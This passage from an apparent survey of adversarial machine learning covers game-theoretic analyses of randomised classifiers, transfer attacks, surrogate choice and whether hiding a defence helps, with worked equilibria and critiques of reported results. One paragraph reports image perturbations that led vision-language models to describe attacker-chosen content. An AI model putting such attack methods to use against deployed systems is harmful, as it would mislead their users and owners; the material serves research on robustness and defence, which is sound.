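Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier labels x positive. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that labels x positive when h(x) is above t. An attacker who wants a positive input mislabelled moves it to the reachable point where h is lowest. If h is 0.3 there, the randomised classifier errs 70% of the time, and 70% of the thresholds give a fixed classifier that errs. The same holds for negatives, which the attacker moves to where h is highest. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers therefore have the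 same risk as the randomised one, so at least one of them has a risk that is no higher.

On the line, h is 1/2 beyond either boundary and 0 in between. A threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that labels both ends positive and has a risk of 1 under attack. A higher threshold gives the classifier that labels everything negative, which has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which is also the risk of the mixture.

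The better classifier may lie outside the set the defender started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe where to find it for mixtures and for classifiers that add random noise. For a mixture, it is a weighted vote, which requires running every model on every input. The mixture runs only one model per input, so a defender with limited computing power may still prefer it.

This theorem is consistent with the results on attacks that carry a penalty. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.3, fooling only the added classifier succeeded 20% of the time, which wasn't worth the penalty. If the defender replaces the mixture with a fixed classifier at a random threshold, and the attacker knows which one, the same move is certain to succeed for 20% of the thresholds. The move is worth the penalty in those cases, so the fixed classifiers do worse on average than the mixture. Similarly, the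 app store needs to randomise because the attacker would know from any fixed rule exactly how much is safe to take.

The theorem also fails with more than two classes. Suppose there are equal numbers of pictures of cats, dogs and foxes, and the attacker can turn a cat or a dog into the same ambiguous picture, a dog or a fox into a second, and a fox or a cat into a third. A fixed classifier has to give each ambiguous picture a single label. If it labels both of the cats' ambiguous pictures "cat", it classifies every cat correctly, but the attacker can make it misclassify every dog and fox. No fixed classifier can protect more than one of the three classes, so the risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two possible labels has a risk of only 1/2.

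The improvement comes from the cycle of three conflicts, which can't arise with only two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study such conflicts in discrete data. They conclude that randomisation can be crucial for robustness when there are many classes.

In other games, the attacker has one attack that is best against every defence, so hiding the defence is pointless. Pal and Vidal (2020) analysed such a game in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. The classifier is fixed. The attacker and defender each add a change of length at most ε to the input simultaneously, and the attacker wins if the classifier's label changes. The attacker can choose a different change for each input, but the defender must use the same change, or the same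 distribution over changes, for all inputs.

Pal and Vidal assume that the boundary is flat near every input. The attacker's best choice is then always the fast gradient method, which takes one step of length ε straight towards the boundary. For each input, some of the defender's changes protect the label from any attack. The defender does best to choose a change that protects as many inputs as possible, and Pal and Vidal prove that choosing at random among all such changes forms an equilibrium with the fast gradient method. They call this defence randomised smoothing, although the usual method of that name adds Gaussian noise that does not depend on the classifier.

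A simple modification of the proof shows that the defender can also pick one of the best changes and use it every time. In experiments on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits, the defence raised average accuracy under the single-step gradient attack from 53.3% to 71.2%. Against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 94.0%. As the theory predicts, the single-step attack was more effective with and without the defence.

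### Do random classifiers resist real attacks?

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defence with two neural networks. They trained one by adversarial training and the other on attacks against the first, then chose between them at random, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the mixture labelled 55% of inputs correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Without an attack, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

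Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the test had been too weak. The test's attack repeatedly moved the input in the direction that most increased the loss averaged over the two networks. For linear classifiers, the paper proved that this amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the mixture.

For example, suppose the defender uses each of two classifiers half the time. Their boundaries are perpendicular, an input lies at distance 1 from each, and the attacker can move the input by 1.2. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the mixture half the time. The averaged attack moves diagonally, which brings the input only about 0.85 closer to each boundary. It crosses neither, so the input wrongly appears safe.

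Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that adjusts the input to fool each classifier in turn, starting with the one most likely to be chosen, and keeps each adjustment if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. On CIFAR-10, across five types of network, this attack made the mixture less accurate than a single adversarially trained network. The mixture's apparent 13-point advantage therefore came from the choice of attack. Pinot and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it assumes that both the attack and the defender's response to it are optimal, which training a network does not guarantee.

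*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) later derived the limits of such mixtures and the conditions under which they help. It also introduced a training method and reported that the resulting mixtures defended well against strong attacks.

Meunier and colleagues found a smaller gain when they trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, beating ordinary adversarial training by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Their final test also used gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, so a weak attack could account for part of even this small gain.

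Finding the equilibrium is part of the difficulty. The algorithms with guarantees in that paper choose the best odds for a fixed list of classifiers, but don't train the classifiers. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that does both. In each round, it generates slightly random attacks on the average of the defender's past mixtures, adjusts every network to reduce its loss on those attacks, and raises the odds of choosing the networks with the lowest loss. They proved that an idealised version with infinitely small steps converges to a mixed equilibrium.

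For spam filters, *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* lets both players of the Nash prediction game draw their choices from bell-shaped distributions. The defender chooses the mean and spread of each of the filter's weights, and the sender does the same for the altered emails. An equilibrium exists if each player's average cost is continuous and has no separate valleys as that player's own settings change. The paper does not require a unique equilibrium, because the strong regularisation needed to guarantee uniqueness could make the filter less secure.

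The experiments used an attacker who knew the classifier exactly and did not follow the equilibrium strategy. They measured how many attacks the classifier caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate inputs. On TREC 2007 spam and on malicious PDF files, the randomised method caught more attacks than both an ordinary support vector machine and the Nash version without randomisation. On handwritten digits, it only matched the better of the existing robust methods.

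Randomness may not be the reason for these gains, and the paper leaves the question open. Secrecy can't explain the gains, because an attacker who already knows the exact classifier learns nothing more from seeing the random draw. A support vector machine designed for the worst case, which does not randomise, also resisted the spam and PDF attacks well. On spam, both methods spread weight more evenly over the words, so the attacker had to change more words.

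### One draw or a new draw for each input

The defender can draw one classifier at random after training and keep it secret, or draw a new one for every input. If the attacker sends a single input and sees nothing beforehand, the two methods give the same average risk. Queries, like the trial messages in the links-or-wording game, help the attacker only if the defender keeps the same classifier.

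In the example on the line, a defender who tosses the coin only once uses either the left or the right classifier for every input. The attacker can find out which by submitting an input at 1, since the right classifier labels it positive and the left one labels it negative. This single query raises the risk from 3/4 to 1. If the defender tosses the coin again for every input, the risk stays at 3/4 however many queries the attacker sends.

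*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds a similar difference in a setting where people change their own data, at some cost, to get a favourable decision. Mixtures of two decision trees kept their advantage when people pooled what they had observed, but a secret fixed classifier did not. The mixtures outperformed the best single tree only when the cost of changing the data was neither very low nor very high. This is consistent with the game of Pinot and colleagues, where randomising helps by making some attacks not worth the penalty.

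If the defender makes a new draw for each input, the attacker can try again after a failure. If an altered file gets past a malware detector half the time, at least one of five identical copies gets through with probability 31/32, or about 97%. The defender could store each label and reuse it for identical files, but the attacker might get a new draw by changing an unimportant byte.

Some defenders also need consistent answers. A bank, for example, may not want to approve a payment on Monday and block an identical one on Tuesday. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making many draws in advance and labelling every input by a majority vote among them. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. With high probability, the resulting fixed classifier has a loss under attack closely related to that of the randomised one. This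 guarantee does not depend on keeping the draws secret.

The vote helps most where a large majority of draws give the correct label. On the line, each draw is either the left or the right classifier, so the vote always matches the one drawn more often. The defender therefore ends up using one of the two original classifiers, which has a risk of 1 under attack.

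## How well can an attacker do who knows only the type of classifier?

When a defender draws a classifier at random, the attacker doesn't know which one will be used. An attacker who cannot send queries is just as unsure when the defender uses one fixed classifier and keeps it secret. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) study how such an attacker should prepare, and call the setting "NoBox", short for non-interactive black box. The attacker sees nothing of the target before attacking, so the two sides choose simultaneously.

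The attacker knows a class of models, ℱ, that contains the target, such as all networks with a certain architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections). The attacker also has data similar to the target's training data and can train a surrogate from the same class. The narrower ℱ is, the more the attacker knows about the target, from very little when ℱ contains every network of a popular design to everything when ℱ contains only the target.

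A real attacker may not have even this much. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) asked whether training data might be even more precious than a trained model. Bose and colleagues require only similar data, which is easier to get if the target's owner trained it on public images rather than private medical records.

### A surrogate that resists

In an ordinary transfer attack, the surrogate stays fixed, so the attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Bose and colleagues let the surrogate adapt. They train a generator g, a program that takes an input x, its true label y and a random number z, and produces an altered input. At the same time, they train the surrogate f to label the altered inputs correctly. The two play a zero-sum game:

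max_{g ∈ 𝒢_ε} min_{f ∈ ℱ} E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, and E averages over the inputs and the random numbers. The set 𝒢_ε contains the generators that never move an input by more than ε, so d(g(x, y, z), x) ≤ ε. For images, the distance d is the largest change to any pixel.

For a given generator, the minimum is the lowest loss of any classifier in ℱ. The attacker looks for the generator that makes this minimum as high as possible, and V is the resulting value. If the target belongs to ℱ, its average loss on the equilibrium attack is at least V, because no classifier in ℱ can have a lower loss on that attack. No other generator guarantees a loss higher than V.

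The guarantee is stronger for a smaller class of classifiers, because the minimum is taken over fewer of them. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The best attack against classifiers with a straight boundary shifts all the points of one crescent in the same direction. If the boundaries are curved, the best attack pushes the tips of the crescents together, and the guaranteed loss is lower.

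In practice, the attacker can ignore classifiers that work badly on ordinary inputs, because nobody would use them. Bose and colleagues therefore add λ times the surrogate's loss on unaltered data to the objective, and they found that the most effective attacks required a positive λ. The guarantee then applies to the sum of the two terms, so a target with a lower loss on unaltered data has a higher minimum loss on altered data.

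### When does the order of choice not matter?

Write φ(f, g) for the average loss. Proposition 1 of the paper gives conditions under which

min_f max_g φ(f, g) = max_g min_f φ(f, g).

As in the earlier minimax theorems, equality means that the attacker gains nothing by first seeing the defender's best choice, which here is the most robust classifier in the class.

The proposition requires the loss and the distance to be convex, and the attacker must be able to use any generator that respects the limit ε. The class ℱ must also be convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two classifiers in ℱ always gives another classifier in ℱ. The set of all possible classifiers is convex, and so is the set of linear classifiers with fixed features. The set of networks with a fixed architecture is not, because reproducing the average output of two networks generally takes a larger network. Bose and colleagues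 argue that networks come close to meeting the condition, since large ones can approximate almost any function, but they don't prove the result for networks. They also have no guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

Two reviewers thought the proof was wrong, one because the loss need not be concave in the generator. The published proof avoids this problem by treating the attacker's choice as a probability distribution over altered inputs. The attacker can mix two attacks by using z as a coin toss, and the loss of the mixture is the weighted average of their losses. Each permitted distribution comes from some generator, so the proof describes the attacker's options differently without changing them.

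The attacker's guarantee of V follows from the definition of the max-min, not from the proposition, so it also holds for networks. But if ℱ is not convex, an attacker who sees the most robust classifier may be able to do more damage than V.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) prove a related theorem in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. It covers two classes, with no restriction on the classifier, and many losses, including some non-convex ones. They show that certain attacks are the strongest possible against every classifier that minimises the loss under attack. Such attacks depend on the data and not on a particular model, which might explain why attacks transfer so often. Bose's blog post about the paper *Adversarial Example Games*, which has the same title, similarly describes that paper's method as "an attack on the data distribution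 itself".

### The linear equilibrium

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues find the equilibrium exactly. The score wᵀx and the loss log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)) are the same as in Nash logistic regression. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε.

Against known weights w, the attacker does best to move every feature by the full ε in the direction that hurts. This lowers y wᵀx by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The most robust classifier therefore solves

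w* = argmin_w E[log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁))].

This is a form of L1-regularised logistic regression, with the penalty on the weights inside the loss instead of added to it. If no weight in w* is zero, the equilibrium attack is

g*(x, y) = x − yε sign(w*).

The attack is a best response to w* by construction, and w* is also a best response to the attack. A small change in the weights leaves their signs the same, so with the attack fixed, the loss changes exactly as it does in the problem that defines w*, where the slope at w* is zero. Since the loss is convex in w, no other weights do better, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither player needs to randomise.

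Suppose a classifier separates equal numbers of cats and dogs using two measurements of each photograph. The measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Cats (y = +1) average (2, 1) and dogs average (−2, −1). Without an attack, the best weights are twice the cats' averages, or (4, 2).

With ε = 0.5, the equilibrium attack subtracts 0.5 from both of a cat's measurements and adds 0.5 to both of a dog's. The averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), so the best weights are now (3, 1). Both weights are still positive, so the attack remains the best response. A cat with measurements (0.3, 0.4) has a score of 3 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.3. The attack moves it to (−0.2, −0.1), which lowers its score by 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2 to −0.7, and the classifier labels it a dog.

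The error rates of three classifiers are:

| Weights | No attack | Equilibrium attack | Attack designed for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(4, 2)** | 1.3% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| **(3, 1)** | 1.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| **(2, −1)** | 9.0% | 13.2% | 25.1% |

Every classifier has an error rate of at least 5.7% on the equilibrium attack, but other attacks would do more damage to some classifiers. For example, the classifier with weights (2, −1) treats a high second measurement as a sign of a dog, so the equilibrium attack helps this classifier by lowering a cat's second measurement. An attacker who knew these weights would raise that measurement instead and cause nearly twice as many errors. But this classifier gets 9% of ordinary photographs wrong, so it is an unlikely target and the attacker loses little by ignoring it.

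The condition about zero weights matters when a feature is weak. Suppose cats average only 0.3 on a third measurement, and dogs −0.3. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts both averages by 0.3, to zero, which makes the measurement useless, and the classifier gives it a weight of zero. If the attacker shifted them by the full 0.5, cats would average −0.2 and the classifier could use the measurement in reverse.

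### Tests on digits and small photographs

Bose and colleagues used neural networks for both players. They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.3 for digits and about 0.03 for photographs. They compared it with four existing transfer attacks. The strongest of these was usually the input-diversity attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image while working out how to alter it.

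In the first test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but had different training images from the same collection. The new attack made targets mislabel 89.5% of digits and 87.0% of photographs. The input-diversity attack did equally well on digits but reached 84.0% on photographs.

In the second test, the attacker had the target's training data but not its architecture. The targets were CIFAR-10 networks of five types, including the surrogate's own. These are their average error rates under attack:

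| Surrogate | Best earlier attack | Adversarial Example Games | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | 82.9% | 90.5% | 9.4% |
| **DenseNet-121** | 68.2% | 92.4% | 36.2% |
| **VGG-16** | 62.7% | 92.5% | 47.5% |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 29.9%, which includes a gain of 44.0% for VGG-16, but its error rates give 47.5% for VGG-16 and an average of about 31%. The appendix has less favourable results for a fourth surrogate, a Wide ResNet. With it, the original attack caused errors on only 40.8% of images for VGG-16 targets, compared with 68.3% for the input-diversity attack. A revised version of the original attack reached 86.2%, but still did worse than earlier attacks on two of the five target types.

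The third test used targets trained to resist attacks. The claimed average gain of 47.2% combines 54.1% on digits with 40.3% on photographs. These are relative gains, which can make small differences look large. On an adversarially trained digit network, the error rate rose from 3.1% under the best earlier attack to 5.9%, a 90% gain. On the corresponding photograph network, it rose from 17.2% to 21.6%, compared with 12.9% without any attack. The gains were more substantial against networks trained on attacks prepared on other models. On CIFAR-10, these networks got 41% to 52% of images wrong, compared with 29% to 42% under the best earlier attacks. Each result comes from a single target network, so chance could account for some of the differences.

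The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarizes the case for and against the paper, praised the theory but found that the evaluation "does not always demonstrate the utility of the proposed method". One reviewer asked whether a simpler approach, such as attacking several trained models together, would work as well with less computation. The experiments don't answer this question, because each competing attack was prepared on a single surrogate model.

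### Transfer attacks since 2020

Attackers now have much stronger methods than those in that comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than 100 transfer attacks on ImageNet photographs in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255, about twice the earlier limit for photographs. Averaged over 13 models, five of them with defences, the input-diversity attack succeeded 49.6% of the time and the best attack 91.2%. The best attack that used a trained generator averaged 75.1%. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones under the same conditions, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

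Their benchmark did not include Adversarial Example Games, and Bose and colleagues had named scaling to ImageNet as a major challenge. It included a related game, *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), in which a generator tries to make two surrogates give the same chosen wrong label while the surrogates are trained to disagree as much as possible. This attack was the best of three generator-based attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label, with an average success rate of 46.8%, but it succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an adversarially trained network.

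Defences also make a large difference when the attacker will accept any wrong label. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) limited changes to 4/255 per pixel and found that one of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87% of the time against an undefended network but only 2% of the time against a defence published in 2020. The success rates of 38% to 71% against the adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark are not directly comparable, because that benchmark allowed changes four times as large and also counted images that the network would have misclassified without an attack.

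Transfer attacks also work on large models that describe images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that a model would describe something the attacker had chosen. They succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the same attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time against the older GPT-5.4. The test set-up probably explains part of this gap, so neither paper's figures reliably estimate the danger to a particular system.

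### What the equilibrium means for a real target

In the Nash prediction game, the defender chose the filter with the sender in mind, but in Adversarial Example Games the target's owner is not a player. The attacker trains both the generator and the surrogate, which represents the most resistant classifier the owner could have chosen. The equilibrium gives the attacker a plan with a guaranteed minimum payoff, much as the equilibrium odds in the links-or-wording game capped the defender's loss. It doesn't predict the owner's behaviour, because the real owner may have trained the target years earlier with no thought of attacks.

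In theory, an owner who learned of the attack in advance and trained on it still could not get the loss below V, because V is the lowest loss that any classifier in the class can reach on that attack. Drawing a classifier from the class at random would not help, since an average of losses that are all at least V is also at least V. To get below V, the owner would have to use something outside the class, such as a larger network or a step that cleans images before they are classified.

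However, the guarantee may be of little use to the attacker. It is for the average loss, which can be substantial even when every label is correct. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the right label a probability just over one half makes no errors but has an average loss of about 0.69. A broad class also tends to have a low V. People can still recognise the altered photographs, so a class broad enough to include a classifier that recognises images as well as a person does would guarantee the attacker almost nothing.

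The guarantee therefore can't explain error rates above 90% on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 21.6%, which suggests that the ordinary networks were far from the most resistant available. The attack works against a typical target mainly because the owner hasn't prepared for it and the target shares weaknesses with the surrogate. Adversarial training can remove much of the attacker's advantage, although the network may then make more mistakes on ordinary images.

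## Does it help to keep secret whether a classifier is defended?

Attacks prepared on undefended surrogates usually do little damage to networks trained to resist altered images. An attacker who expects a defended target can use a defended surrogate instead, but without queries has to guess whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues asked how much keeping this secret helps the defender against transfer attacks.

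### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist altered images, and the undefended ones were trained normally. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each dataset, the defended surrogates were the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended models.

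In the conference version of the paper, Fenaux and colleagues average the results over all nine attacks and all three defended surrogates. These are the targets' error rates:

| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, undefended** | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| **CIFAR-10, defended** | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| **ImageNet, undefended** | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
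| **ImageNet, defended** | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks added 8.1 percentage points of error with a defended surrogate and 2.5 with an undefended one, a ratio of 3.2. On ImageNet the ratio was about 2.4. The ratios were higher against undefended targets, where an undefended surrogate added 3.7 times as many errors as a defended one on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 times as many on ImageNet.

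The longer version of the paper understates some of these effects. VNI-FGSM is an attack that alters an image in small steps and steadies their direction so that they depend less on the particular surrogate. Against defended targets, the paper reports increases of roughly 4 times on CIFAR-10 and 3.86 times on ImageNet for this attack. But the added errors rose from 3.40 to 17.19 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.67 to 8.07 on ImageNet, making them about 5.1 and 4.8 times as large. The paper gives the growth relative to the starting amount in these two cases and plain ratios elsewhere.

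Not every attack followed the pattern. On ImageNet, the two weakest attacks did slightly better against defended targets when they used an undefended surrogate. Another attack, LGV, caused error rates above 90% on undefended CIFAR-10 targets even when it started from the median or the most robust defended surrogate. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this undoes the defence.

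The surrogate's robustness seemed to matter little, as long as it had some defence. Across ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between robustness and attack success was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Djilani and colleagues had found the same pattern on ImageNet in 2024. Undefended surrogates did better than defended ones by an average of 35 percentage points against an undefended target, and defended surrogates did better by 6.4 points against defended targets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared architecture could make up for a mismatch, using two networks that had the same design but only one of which was defended. Each of seven attacks fooled the defended network at most 2.2% of the time when prepared on the undefended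 one, and at most 6.4% of the time in the other direction.

The pattern changes when the attacker may alter images more. With a limit of 16/255, *Defense That Attacks* found that defended surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. They cut accuracy to 13% on defended targets and 27% on undefended ones, compared with 48% and 33% for undefended surrogates. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know whether the target is defended. However, the defended models had trained against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of what the attack used. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that changes as large as 16/255 may spoil the picture, so that many models fail without sharing a weakness.

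### Solving the game for one attack

Fenaux and colleagues turned their measurements into a zero-sum game for each attack and image collection. The defender chooses an undefended or a defended model, the attacker chooses an undefended or a defended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's average error rate. The defended surrogate is the median one. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs in percent are:

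| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker wants to match the defender's choice of a defended or undefended model, and the defender wants to avoid a match. An undefended model can do better under attack because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Without an attack, the undefended models have an error rate of 24.22% and the defended ones 28.34%. An attack from a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points to the undefended models' error rate and 8.07 to the defended models', so the undefended models still have the lower error rate.

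No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players have to mix. Let p be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The attacker's expected payoff is

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 30.01 + 28.15p

with an undefended surrogate, and

34.84p + 36.41(1 − p) = 36.41 − 1.57p

with a defended one. These are equal when 29.72p = 6.40, so p = 0.2153.

Now let q be the probability that the attacker uses an undefended surrogate. The error rate is 34.84 + 23.32q for an undefended target and 36.41 − 6.40q for a defended one. The two rates are equal when 29.72q = 1.57, so q = 0.0528. In equilibrium, the defender uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%.

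Fenaux and colleagues compare the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which the defender announces one fixed choice and the attacker matches its own choice to it. The defender can then expect an error rate of 58.16% without a defence and 36.41% with one, so it chooses the defended model. Its error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than in the simultaneous game, a difference of about 17 of the 5,000 ImageNet pictures in the test.

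On CIFAR-10, the same attack gives a different kind of equilibrium:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 85.55 | 15.68 |
| **Defended surrogate** | 29.82 | 29.47 |

Here the defended model is better against either surrogate. The attacker can work this out and use a defended surrogate, so the error rate is 29.47% with or without disclosure. But this result depends on a gap of only 0.35 points in the bottom row. With the least robust defended surrogate, that row would be 22.28 and 22.61, and the defender would again do best to mix, although disclosure would raise the error rate by only 0.03 points.

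### The cost of disclosure for all nine attacks

These are the increases in error rate, in percentage points, when the defender has to announce a fixed choice:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **AutoAttack** | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| **PGN** | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **VNI-FGSM** | 0 | 0.34 |
| **Admix** | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| **OPS** | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| **CDTP** | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **BIA, LGV and SSAH** | 0 | 0 |

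Disclosure leaves the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, most of all against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for white-box tests of defences. But a sensible attacker would not use AutoAttack for a transfer attack on CIFAR-10, because even with disclosure it causes an error rate of only 25.05%, compared with 29.47% for VNI-FGSM.

Fenaux and colleagues therefore also let the attacker choose among all nine attacks, each with a defended or undefended surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the attacker always uses VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate, the defender always uses a defended model, and disclosure again doesn't hurt the defender. On ImageNet, the attacker uses this combination 95.82% of the time and uses OPS with an undefended surrogate the rest of the time. The defender uses an undefended model 11.73% of the time. Disclosure hurts the defender by 0.18 percentage points, or about 9 pictures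 in 5,000.

The attacker gains far more from being able to use defended surrogates. With only undefended ones, the best attack on defended models adds 4.61 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 3.67 on ImageNet. When the attacker can choose any surrogate, the error rate at equilibrium is 17.19 and 7.89 points higher than that of the defended models without an attack. These increases are 3.7 and 2.15 times as large. Many published tests of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates and so make defended models look safer than they are. In their 2026 benchmark of more than 100 attacks, Wang and colleagues still prepared the ensemble attacks, which use several surrogates at once, on four undefended networks.

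### What does the defender have to hide?

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model is defended can benefit the defender. Their calculation shows this only in comparison with announcing a fixed choice, the defender's only option in their Stackelberg game. If the ImageNet defender instead announced that each image had an independent 21.53% chance of going to an undefended model, the attacker would get 36.07% with either surrogate, the same as in the simultaneous game. In a zero-sum game, revealing the best odds does not hurt the defender, so the measured loss comes entirely from committing to one model instead of randomizing.

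The defender still has to keep each draw secret, as in the links-or-wording game. An attacker who saw each draw and matched the attack to it would raise the error rate to 41.09%, compared with 36.41% for a defender who always uses a defended model and says so.

Secrecy without mixing gives no guarantee either. If the defender always uses a defended model, an attacker who guesses this gets 36.41%, the same as with disclosure. The guess isn't difficult, since most owners who worry about attacks will have a defence.

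Secrecy may be worth more against attackers who guess badly. An attacker who follows the usual research practice and prepares VNI-FGSM on an undefended surrogate causes an error rate of 30.01% on defended ImageNet models, 6.40 points less than with a matching surrogate. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 13.79 points. If announcing the defense leads such an attacker to switch to a matching surrogate, the defender loses many times as much accuracy as the equilibrium comparison suggests. These experiments don't test whether real attackers are this careless.

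The payoffs are also averages over public models, while a real defender has particular ones. The ImageNet figures for defended targets come from 17 models. If an owner's defended model made 2 points fewer ordinary mistakes than their average, and the attack added the same number of errors as before, the defended model would be better against both surrogates in the VNI-FGSM game. The owner would then have no reason to randomize between defended and undefended models, and would lose nothing by disclosing the defense.

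Fenaux and colleagues suggest that defenders might gain more by mixing several defences, especially if attacks transfer poorly between them. This condition may be hard to meet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Some blur or compress the image, and others rebuild it with an image-generating model. Attacks prepared on a single purifier got past the others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Switching at random among such purifiers would achieve little, because the attacker hardly needs to know which one is in use.

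### When is a defence worth its cost in accuracy?

In these games the attacker alters every image. A real classifier mostly handles ordinary inputs, on which an undefended model makes fewer mistakes than a defended one. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) analysed a simultaneous game that accounts for this and in which attacks cost money.

The attacker controls at most a fraction r of all inputs and decides whether to alter them. The defender has an undefended model (model 1) and a defended one (model 2). Model i labels a share aᵢ of ordinary inputs and a share bᵢ of altered inputs correctly. The defended model is worse on ordinary inputs and better on altered ones, so a₁ > a₂ > b₂ > b₁. If a share ρ of all inputs is altered, the model's overall accuracy is

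cᵢ(ρ) = (1 − ρ)aᵢ + ρbᵢ.

The defender earns a reward for each correct label and pays a penalty for each wrong one, plus the cost of running the model. If both models cost the same to run, the defender simply wants the higher accuracy. The undefended model has it when (1 − ρ)(a₁ − a₂) > ρ(b₂ − b₁), or

ρ < (a₁ − a₂) / [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)].

The attacker pays K to alter an input, earns R if the attack succeeds and loses F if it fails. With a success rate of s, the average profit is Rs − F(1 − s) − K. An attack is therefore worthwhile when s exceeds the break-even rate

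μ = (K + F)/(R + F).

Take an invented example in which the undefended model labels 95% of ordinary inputs and 5% of altered ones correctly, and the defended model 87% and 45%. The defender's threshold is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.40) = 1/6. Attacks succeed 95% of the time against the undefended model and 55% against the defended one. The equilibrium depends on the attacker's costs and reach:

| Break-even success rate | Attacker controls less than 1/6 of inputs | Attacker controls more than 1/6 of inputs |
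|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.55** | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence |
| **0.55 to 0.95** | Attack, no defence | Both players mix |
| **Above 0.95** | No attack, no defence | No attack, no defence |

Suppose the attacker controls half of all inputs, with R = 1, F = 1 and K = 0.5, so μ = 0.75. The defender then uses each model half the time, which brings the success rate to exactly 75%. The attacker alters a third of the inputs under its control, or one sixth of all inputs. Both models have an overall accuracy of 80%.

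Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such mixed equilibria matter much in practice, because a small change in one player's odds makes the other switch to a fixed choice. They also expect μ to be close to zero, since failed attacks usually go unpunished and successful ones can be worth much more than they cost. The attacker then always attacks, and the defender's decision depends only on whether r exceeds the threshold.

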